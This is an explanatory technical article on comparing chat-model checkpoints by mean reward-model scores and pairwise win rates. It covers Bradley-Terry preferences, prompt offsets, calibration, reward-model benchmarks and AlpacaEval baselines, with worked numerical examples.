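# Reward model scores and pairwise win rates for comparing chat model checkpoints

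## What is compared: checkpoints, reward models and win rates

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during or at the end of training. Teams that train chat models save many checkpoints and have to choose among them. The latest is not always the best. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training recipe under which the model's conversational quality peaked early and then collapsed. Suppose a team must decide which of two checkpoints, A or B, to ship. Both have answered the same 500 prompts, including requests for a letter to a landlord and a poem to a retiring colleague, so the team has 1,000 answers to compare.

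A developer comparing two checkpoints can run every answer through a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and compare the two averages. Or it can ask a person or a language model which of the two answers to each prompt is better, and count wins. Developers use both methods. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes taking the checkpoints from every 200th training step and selecting the one with the best reward on validation prompts. Reflection AI has a language model compare each candidate's answers to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six other models.

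### Answers without a key

A short script can grade a checkpoint on maths problems, which have a correct result, and on programming tasks, where the code passes or fails its tests. The script needs a known answer or a precise specification. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use learned reward models when neither exists or when getting one would cost too much.

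A letter to a landlord can't be graded against an answer key, because many different letters would do and the qualities that make one better than another can conflict. Reflection AI asks its annotators to rate answers on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Giving each attribute a fixed weight would not reliably predict which answer annotators prefer overall, because the weights changed as the checkpoints improved. Coverage had the largest influence when annotators rated early, weak checkpoints, but with later, stronger ones it mattered less and focus mattered more.

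### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trace such data to four distributions: one over prompts, one for each of the two answer generators, and one for the label, given the prompt and both answers. A team chooses the prompts and generators but cannot specify the distribution of the labels, which depends on who or what judges the answers.

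Labelling methods differ considerably. Reflection AI has five annotators judge each pair and averages the three judgments that agree most. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) takes pairs of Reddit stories and treats the one with more votes as preferred, even if no one compared the two directly.

People disagree with one another, so a model of preference data has to predict probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 with "playing strengths" for its scores, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a score r, and

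P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any difference between two scores into a win probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Those odds, 1.5 and 2.33, multiply to 3.5, so the model implies a single value for the probability that A beats C, about 0.78. This is a strong assumption, and Fang and colleagues point to rock-paper-scissors as a contest that no set of scores can reproduce.

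When developers train a reward model, the items are answers, and r is the quality of one answer to one prompt. When they rank chat models from the results of many comparisons, the items are whole models, and r is a model's strength across all prompts.

### Training a reward model, and training against it

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, derives the training loss from the formula above. For each pair the network scores the chosen and the rejected answer separately, and the loss is

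loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the network until the average loss over all pairs is small, which amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible. Most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

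The trained network can score a single answer, although its training data contained only pairs. Its scores have no natural zero, because the loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change it. Where annotators have given ratings instead of choices, a developer can train the network to predict the ratings, as Liu and colleagues describe, and the scores then use the same scale as the ratings.

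In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model serves to train the chat model. The chat model, or policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of the rest. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the group's mean reward, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) outlines. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

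maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference model),

where y is the policy's answer to x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied. The first term is the policy's mean reward, so training pushes up the very number by which the team may later compare its checkpoints.

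Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. They show that one can recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, by comparing the probabilities of the best possible policy for the objective above with the reference model's. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only reward differences, so the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, without sampling or scoring new answers. But a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a better checkpoint. Zhang and Ranganath show that a policy can lower its loss by ordering the pairs in its training data more accurately, yet write worse answers because it has shifted probability towards poor ones that the data do not contain. They recommend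 choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

### Mean reward and win rate

Take n prompts x₁ to xₙ, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the answers that checkpoints A and B give to prompt xᵢ. Then

mean reward of A = (1/n) × Σ r(xᵢ, aᵢ)

win rate of A over B = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ)

where w is 1 if the judge prefers A's answer, 0 if the judge prefers B's, and ½ for a tie. If the judge supplies a probability that A's answer is better, w can be that probability. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run would give different answers. Both formulas therefore estimate an average over prompts and over all the answers that each checkpoint might have given.

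This small example uses invented numbers. The reward model scored each answer on its own, and a language model acting as judge (an LLM judge) compared the two answers to each prompt.

| Prompt | Reward, A | Reward, B | A minus B | Probability that A wins, from the rewards | LLM judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 | 0.62 | A |
| Inflation, for a ten-year-old | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.60 | A |
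| Weekend in Lisbon | 1.5 | 1.2 | +0.3 | 0.57 | tie |
| Poem for a retiring colleague | −0.6 | 1.4 | −2.0 | 0.12 | B |

A's mean reward is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95 and B's is 4.6 / 4 = 1.15, so B is ahead by 0.20. The LLM judge gives A two wins and a tie, a win rate of 2.5 / 4 = 62.5%. Counting wins by the reward model's scores gives A a win rate of 75%, because A scores higher on three of the four prompts. Averaging the probabilities in the fifth column gives A 48%. These figures are all correct, and A's bad poem accounts for most of the difference between them, because A loses two points of reward on it but only one win. To interpret a reported win rate, one needs to know who judged and how the wins were counted.

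The two measures are still related. On each prompt, the difference in reward is the log-odds that A wins, according to the reward model. The average of those log-odds is −0.20, which equals the gap between the mean rewards. Zhang and Ranganath state the general result that mean reward is a win rate computed with log-odds instead of probabilities, plus a constant that depends only on the opponent. This holds if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with these scores.

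Zhang and Ranganath also prove a stronger claim in favour of win rates. They require that an evaluation score rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, given one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, and that it weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. Only win rates, and variants that average some increasing function of the preference probability, meet both conditions. The proof assumes that preference data is the only evidence about quality, so it doesn't account for other grounds a team may have for trusting its reward model, such as a good record of predicting careful ratings.

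### What each number belongs to

A reward model scores each answer separately, so anyone with the same reward model can score a new checkpoint later and compare the result with an older checkpoint's score on the same prompts. A win rate comes from one judge's comparisons of two models, so interpreting it requires knowing the opponent. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports win rates of 62% for a model with one billion parameters and 63.4% for one with eight billion, each measured against that model's own starting version. These figures don't show that the two models are about equally good, and the paper warns against comparing them across sizes.

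A win rate depends on the judge as well as the opponent. Raychev and colleagues rated successive checkpoints of a policy using pairwise verdicts from two judges, the small one that had supplied the policy's training signal and a larger one that was not used in training. They fitted a separate scale for each judge and caution that equal ratings on the two scales are not evidence that the judges agree about any particular answer.

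Comparisons also don't show how good either answer is. Two useless letters to the landlord produce a win or a tie, just as two excellent ones would. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes the same problem in training, where the label marks one answer in a pair as the loser even when both are better than anything the policy currently writes. The paper reports reward model scores as well as win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark.

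Pairwise judging also requires many more comparisons as the number of checkpoints grows. Ten checkpoints need ten sets of scores, but they form 45 pairs. *SCAN* (2025) rejects pairwise judging for this reason, although it describes the method as typically more reliable. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed baseline brings the count back to ten, but the results may not show how any two checkpoints would fare against each other.

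### Grading one answer or comparing two

Whether to average scores or count wins is a separate choice from whether the judge evaluates answers singly or in pairs. The reward model in the table scored one answer at a time, and its scores still yielded a win rate of 75%. An LLM judge can evaluate answers either way, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a prompt for each. With one, the judge grades a single answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. With the other, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. A team can average the single-answer grades as it would average rewards, or compare them question by question and count wins.

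The evidence on the two formats is mixed. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, LLM judges graded answers on a five-point scale, seeing either one answer at a time or both answers to a prompt together. Seeing both made the judges up to 18% more accurate at identifying the preferred answer. But in *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025), superficial features that an LLM judge favours reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two LLM judges graded two sets of answers separately, and the average difference between the sets was 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 respectively, which was not statistically significant. The same judges still named winners when they had to choose, and on many questions with almost no gap in grades, the winner changed between repetitions.

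A judge that sees both answers seems to detect finer differences, but also to report some that are irrelevant or don't exist. In training, Reflection AI found that pairwise verdicts gave a better signal than grades for single answers, which bunched into about a quarter of the available range. Its pairwise judge, which the company recalibrates against fresh human labels, predicted that Beam would beat the rival model GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters put the figure at 56.3%. The match is close, but it covers only one pair of models, and the judge had been tuned to agree with people.

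## Scoring checkpoints with a fixed reward model

To compare two checkpoints by mean reward, a team keeps everything the same except the checkpoint, because a new set of prompts or a different sampling temperature can change the mean by more than the difference between the checkpoints.

### From frozen reward model to paired difference

The team first picks a reward model and fixes its parameters, the template that joins prompt and answer into a single input, and the maximum length of that input. Some reward models produce several scores, one for each quality that annotators rated, so the team must also decide which to use or how to combine them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored answers with six published reward models and, for three of them, used only the helpfulness output. They cut inputs off at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a checkpoint that writes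 very long answers would be scored on unfinished text. Numerical precision matters far less. When they repeated the scoring for three reward models on different hardware with more precise arithmetic, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

Next, the team fixes the prompts and decoding settings. The prompts should resemble what users will ask, and neither checkpoint should have been trained on them. Decoding settings control how a model turns its probabilities into text. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable next token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable tokens more often. Both checkpoints should run with the settings planned for the released model, because a checkpoint that writes well at a temperature of 0.2 may ramble at 1.0.

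Each checkpoint then answers every prompt, once or several times, and the reward model scores all the answers. If a checkpoint wrote several answers to a prompt, the team averages their scores first, so that every prompt counts equally. For prompt xᵢ the paired difference is

dᵢ = r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ),

and the result of the comparison is the average of dᵢ over all n prompts. This equals the difference between the two mean rewards. The individual differences are still worth keeping, because they show whether A leads on most prompts or owes its lead to a few.

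If an answer has no usable score, for instance because the checkpoint never finished it, the team should drop that prompt for both checkpoints and report how often each one failed. If it drops the prompt for only one, it compares averages over different prompts, which isn't valid for reward model scores. The team should also store the answers so that it can rescore old checkpoints if it later replaces its reward model.

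### Prompt offsets

Take a trained reward model r and build a second one, r′, by adding a number c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

This number, the prompt offset, can be different for every prompt. For a training pair the two reward models give

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

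r′ and r therefore have the same Bradley-Terry loss on every pair, so no amount of pairwise data can show which is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states this result as a proposition and warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

A mean reward of 3.2 thus has no meaning alone. Adding 10 to the reward on every prompt would raise the mean for the same answers to 13.2, and subtracting 3.2 would lower it to zero. The original reward model and both shifted versions would fit the human choices equally well.

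Two prompts from the earlier invented example, the letter and the poem, show when the offset matters. The second column of the table repeats the original scores. The other columns show the scores with offsets added, first +3 for the letter and −1 for the poem, then −3 for the letter and +1 for the poem.

| | Original | Letter +3, poem −1 | Letter −3, poem +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's letter | 2.1 | 5.1 | −0.9 |
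| B's letter | 1.6 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| A's poem | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| B's poem | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Mean of A | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Mean of B | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| A minus B, same two prompts | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| A's letter minus B's poem | +0.7 | +4.7 | −3.3 |

When both checkpoints answer both prompts, A trails B by 0.75 whatever the offsets are. If A answers only the letter prompt and B only the poem prompt, A leads by 0.7, leads by 4.7 or trails by 3.3, depending on the offsets, and pairwise training gives no reason to believe one of these results over another.

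In general, if A answers a set of prompts P and B answers a set Q, the offsets change the difference between their means by

(average of c over P) − (average of c over Q).

This term vanishes when P and Q are the same set. When they are separate random samples from one large pool, it is zero on average but can add considerable noise to any single comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human helpfulness ratings, the share was 45% to 65% for eighteen published reward models and language model judges, and 26% for the human ratings. If the share is one half, giving both checkpoints the same prompts halves the variance of the difference between their mean scores, as doubling the number of prompts would.

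Prompts can also change without anyone intending it. A team may replace part of its evaluation set between two training runs, or track the mean reward of answers to real users. A rise in that average could mean that the model improved, or equally that users started asking for things whose answers the reward model scores highly.

Other kinds of training data would fix the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both answers in a pair to address the same prompt. If annotators compare a letter with a poem, the loss depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets. With enough such pairs, the offsets are determined up to a single constant shared by all prompts. The paper recommends mixed pairs for a different reason. Random answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than random answers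 to the same prompt, which makes annotation more reliable if scores follow a normal distribution. But it isn't obvious what annotators mean when they call a poem better than a letter to a landlord. Training on ratings avoids that question and also fixes the offsets, because the loss increases when scores move away from the ratings.

### Log-odds and calibration

Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose that, among pairs with a score gap of 1, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which gives an average loss of 0.58. Doubling every score widens the gap to 2, which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88% and the loss to 0.67. Pairwise training therefore fixes the unit of the scores but not their zero point. A gap of 1 is one unit of log-odds, and it should mean that people like the annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer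 73% of the time.

There are good reasons to doubt that the probabilities implied by score gaps are well calibrated. A flexible network that already orders nearly all its training pairs correctly can reduce its loss further by widening every score gap, which makes it overconfident about new pairs. A new checkpoint's answers may also differ from those in the training data, and the chat model's users may have different preferences from the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step wherever an application needs real probabilities.

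The simplest such step estimates a single number T and replaces the original formula with

P(a beats b) = sigmoid((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / T).

If T is 2, the reward model was overconfident, and a score gap of 1 means a 62% chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer. If T is 0.5, the same gap means an 88% chance. Estimating T requires human choices between answers to the same prompts, preferably from the team's own checkpoints. Dividing scores by T can't change which checkpoint has the higher mean score, but a nonlinear rescaling can.

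Even with perfect calibration, an average gap of 1 does not imply a 73% win rate, because a few large gaps can move the average much more than the win rate, as A's bad poem did in the earlier example.

The size of a gap can also reflect arbitrary differences in how the reward model scores equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The models in the paper's table of top performers scored between about 61 and 88 out of 100 on this part. When two checkpoints are compared, an arbitrary bonus for "red" over "green" averages out if both vary their answers, but it raises the average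 score of a checkpoint that habitually answers "red".

The difference between two reward model scores can be read as log-odds only if the model was trained on pairwise comparisons. If the model was trained to predict ratings, applying the sigmoid to the difference gives a meaningless probability.

### Scores from two reward models

Suppose one reward model puts A ahead by 0.3 and another puts B ahead by 4. The second lead isn't necessarily the larger one, because the two sets of scores may have quite different ranges. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, deal with this by rescaling each reward model's scores over a whole dataset:

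s′ = (s − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores that this reward model gave to any answer. If the first reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 and the second's from −10 to 30, the leads become 0.3 and 0.1.

Two extreme answers determine this scale. One gibberish answer scored −50 would shrink every other gap, so a team may prefer to divide the mean paired difference by the standard deviation of the paired differences instead. Both methods only help a team judge whether A's lead is large compared with the usual variation in that reward model's scores. They don't turn the result into a probability or improve the reward model's ordering of answers.

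The team must also apply the same rescaling to all checkpoints. If it standardises each checkpoint's scores separately, every checkpoint will have a mean of zero, and the differences between their mean scores will disappear. If it recalculates the minimum and maximum whenever a new checkpoint arrives, the rescaled scores it recorded earlier will no longer be comparable with the new ones.

### Poolwise and the information in prompt means

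Pairwise training does not determine the offsets, but the ones a trained network ends up with could still carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether they do in data selection, where a developer has a large pool of answers to many prompts and wants to keep only the best for further training. Their protocol, Poolwise, keeps a fixed share of the answers, usually the top 30% by score, and measures their average human rating. It separately measures how often the reward model correctly orders two answers to the same prompt.

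In one experiment they trained small reward models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on ratings of four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. The squared error between scores and ratings splits into two parts. One measures how well the scores reproduce the differences among the four answers. The other is the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating for the prompt. They trained three versions at each size:

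- The correct-mean version used both parts of the error.
- The permuted-mean version also used both, but with each prompt's mean rating swapped for that of another prompt.
- The omitted-mean version used only the differences among the four answers.

Each version was trained with five random seeds and tested on 1,123 new prompts. At the larger size, the correct-mean model selected answers rated on average 0.118 points higher than those the omitted-mean model selected, and 0.111 points higher than those the permuted-mean model selected, on a scale from 0 to 4. At the smaller size, the differences were 0.095 and 0.122. All these differences were positive for every seed. However, the omitted-mean version was the best at ordering two answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3% for the correct-mean version at the larger size.

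A second experiment adjusted the scores from published reward models without changing the models themselves. For each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, two other language models wrote twelve reference answers. The researchers subtracted the mean score of these references from the scores of the four answers under test. This keeps the order of the answers to each prompt but removes most of the score level specific to the prompt. The subtraction made selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points, whereas it should have improved selection if the prompt levels were pure noise. With the original scores, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, while a random selection would have averaged 2.83. The answers that entered the selection after the subtraction had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the answers they replaced.

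Some prompts in HelpSteer attracted better answers than others, and the original scores partly reflected this. The effect seems to come from the prompts themselves. The correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The practical value is less certain, because a preliminary test found no difference between training a model on one kind of selected data and training it on the other.

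Poolwise tests selection across prompts and does not compare checkpoints. Subtracting reference means causes a loss in that setting, but it does not affect the comparison when checkpoints A and B are scored on the same prompts, because subtracting the same number from both scores on a prompt leaves their difference unchanged.

The problem with absolute thresholds does apply here. For each reward model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that 30% of the answers exceeded on one half of HelpSteer. On the other half, 26% to 35% of the answers exceeded it. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset with different prompts and answers, the share was 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. A rule such as "release the checkpoint if 80% of its answers score above 2" would become stricter or more lenient whenever the prompts change. Average scores for different categories are also hard to compare.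 If B averages 3.1 on programming and 1.9 on poetry, it may still be better at poetry than at programming. Its lead over A on the poetry prompts is a sounder basis for judging its poetry.

The omitted-mean version's advantage at ordering answers to the same prompt did not hold when the same three versions were trained on pairs from HelpSteer2. There, the larger correct-mean model was best at both tasks and ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly, against 65.0% for the omitted-mean model. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that teams comparing checkpoints should choose a reward model like the omitted-mean version.

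### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy on models

A team can choose a reward model by how often it agrees with people about which of two answers is better, or by how well it ranks whole models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures both with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its main part is 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the voter chose. The benchmark also uses the reward model's preferences to rank the 20 chat models in the data, and compares this ranking with the human one by Spearman correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings and around zero for unrelated ones.

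They then tested which measure predicts success in training. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with all answers written by the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer became the chosen one and another of the 16 became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of the chat model on each of the nine datasets, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes. The last column of the table gives their Arena scores.

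| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, % | Spearman correlation, % | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 90.5 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 76.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 89.2 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 88.1 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 1173 |
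| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 76.4 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 86.0 | 1172 |

The original chat model scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no measurable gain. Accuracy on individual votes predicted the Arena scores best, and the Spearman correlation had almost no relation to them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all the reward models in the benchmark but the highest Spearman correlation of the nine in the table.

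That result concerns training. Comparing finished checkpoints is closer to ranking models, so the Spearman column may be the better guide. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their summary of the work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy for tasks that rank single answers, such as training, and Spearman correlation for tasks that rank models, such as evaluation.

A reward model that often misjudges single pairs can still rank checkpoints well because random errors average out. Suppose people prefer A's answer on 60% of prompts, and a reward model identifies the preferred answer only 57% of the time, with random errors. It will score A's answer higher on 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 51.4% of prompts. A is still ahead, but its margin above 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 1.4, so the team needs many more prompts to detect it.

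Systematic errors don't average out across prompts. The benchmark includes a trivial rule, the "naive verbosity model", which amounts to favouring the longer answer. Its accuracy is 59.8%, higher than that of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, but its Spearman correlation is only 33.5%. The rule consistently overrates models that write a lot, so adding prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

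High Spearman correlations also need some caution because the benchmark's 20 chat models ranged from small open models to the best commercial systems of early 2024. Differences that large are easier to rank than those between two checkpoints from the same training run. The ranking is also based on the reward model's preferences within each vote, so it does not directly test whether average raw scores would order the models the same way.

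### Benchmarks and lineage

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. For most of its prompts, a reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct answer among four, in areas that include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The team evaluated 113 reward models, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers by one chat model on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results on those benchmarks was 0.87.

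The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well if they shared the chat model's lineage, meaning the series of models from which it descends. When the lineages differed, performance fell sharply, even if the reward model had one of the top benchmark scores. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, yet the mismatch between them was enough to cause this drop. Reward models also did worse, though by a smaller amount, when their training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning.

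Malik and colleagues did not test whether a reward model ranks finished checkpoints more accurately when it shares their lineage, so this finding doesn't mean that a team should score its checkpoints with such a model. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores, and a good learning signal may need properties that a good measurement does not. The result about prompts is a reason to check a reward model on the kinds of prompts the team will use. If the checkpoints were trained on the reward model's scores, those scores may have risen faster than the checkpoints' quality.

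Benchmark rankings also depend heavily on the selection of test cases. For each pair among ten reward models, Luo and colleagues searched for the answers on which the two models' rescaled scores disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better in each of 450 such cases. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, far below its position on RewardBench 2. Because the method looks only for disputed cases, these percentages are not ordinary accuracies, and they depend on a single language model's verdicts. Still, they show that two reward models with respectable benchmark scores can disagree strongly about particular answers.

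### Agreement within a prompt

Another common test is correlation with human ratings over a large set of answers, which can be misleading for the same reason that raw means are. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports an experiment with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four answers to each. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100, and its grades correlated with reference scores at 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the grades and the reference scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Picking the highest-graded answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

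Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore came largely from agreement about which prompts had good answers, which does not help in choosing among the answers to one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, which left two-thirds of pairs tied. Across five judges, recalibrating the grades without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the chosen answers practically unchanged.

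The paper distinguishes choosing an answer from comparing whole models, and suggests that overall correlation can be appropriate for comparing models. It does not test this by ranking any models. There is reason to doubt the suggestion when two checkpoints answer the same prompts. A reward model could predict exactly which prompts tend to get good answers but give every answer to a prompt the same score. Its overall correlation with human ratings would be high, but every paired difference would be zero, because agreement about prompts cancels out in a paired comparison, just as the offsets do.

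A modest correlation within prompts may still be enough to compare checkpoints. Picking the best of four answers requires a correct decision on each prompt, while a mean paired difference can combine weak evidence from thousands of prompts. The mean difference will have the right sign as long as the reward model's errors don't systematically favour one of the checkpoints. General benchmarks can't show whether this condition holds for a particular team's models. The team can test it by scoring answers to a common set of prompts from several older checkpoints that people have already compared, and checking whether the mean paired differences rank the checkpoints in the same order as the human judgements.

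## Measuring a win rate with an LLM judge or human voters

A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, and replacing either one can change it even if the checkpoint stays the same.

### AlpacaEval step by step

AlpacaEval is a public benchmark that uses an LLM judge. Its developers built it to guide work on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and it later became a leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*:

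1. The model under test answers a fixed set of 805 instructions, which resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's web demo.
2. A fixed baseline answers the same instructions. The baseline is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview.
3. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better.
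4. The average of the 805 probabilities, as a percentage, is the model's win rate.

If the judge gives A's answer a 55% chance of being better on every instruction, averaging those probabilities gives A a win rate of 55%, while counting only which answer the judge favors gives 100%. Which figure is closer to human judgments depends on whether the judge's probabilities are well calibrated.

Unlike a mean reward, a win rate has a fixed scale. It runs from 0% to 100%, and a baseline compared with itself gets 50%. Swapping the two models turns a win rate of 62% into 38%. Dubois and colleagues require any correction to AlpacaEval to keep these properties.

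A team can check its own setup for mistakes by having one checkpoint answer every prompt twice and entering the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. With 805 prompts and win-or-loss verdicts, the result will usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of 50% if the setup is sound. A result of 58% would suggest a fault, such as always showing one set first or cutting off the answers in one set.

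Dubois and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chat models had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They also found that AlpacaEval's LLM judge strongly favours long answers, so they introduced a length-controlled win rate.

### Weak and strong baselines

Suppose people or a judge would prefer A's answer to B's 55% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap between their win rates against a third model depends on how strong that model is:

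| B's win rate against the baseline | A's win rate against the baseline | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 12.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 1.7 |
| 98% | 98.4% | 0.4 |

A is equally far ahead of B in every row. The sigmoid curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends, so the gap between the two checkpoints' win rates is smaller when the baseline nearly always loses or nearly always wins. For a small lead of δ in log-odds, the gap is about p × (1 − p) × δ, where p is the win rate against the baseline. The random error in a win rate also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly than the gap, so the difference becomes harder to detect.

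AlpacaEval's two versions show this compression. The first used text-davinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model, as the baseline. *Self-Judge* (2024) lists win rates of 93.78% for GPT-4 and 93.42% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in that version, a gap of 0.36 points. In the second version, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the same two models got 15.76% and 14.13%, a gap of 1.63 points. The judge also changed between versions, and the new baseline can't account for the whole increase because the gap grew in log-odds too, from 0.06 to 0.13.

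GPT-4 Turbo has since become a weak baseline itself. This version, gpt-4-1106-preview, ranked 284th out of 427 models on the 22 November 2026 text leaderboard from Arena (2026), the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A leading chat model trained in 2026 should therefore have very high win rates on AlpacaEval, with only small differences between checkpoints.
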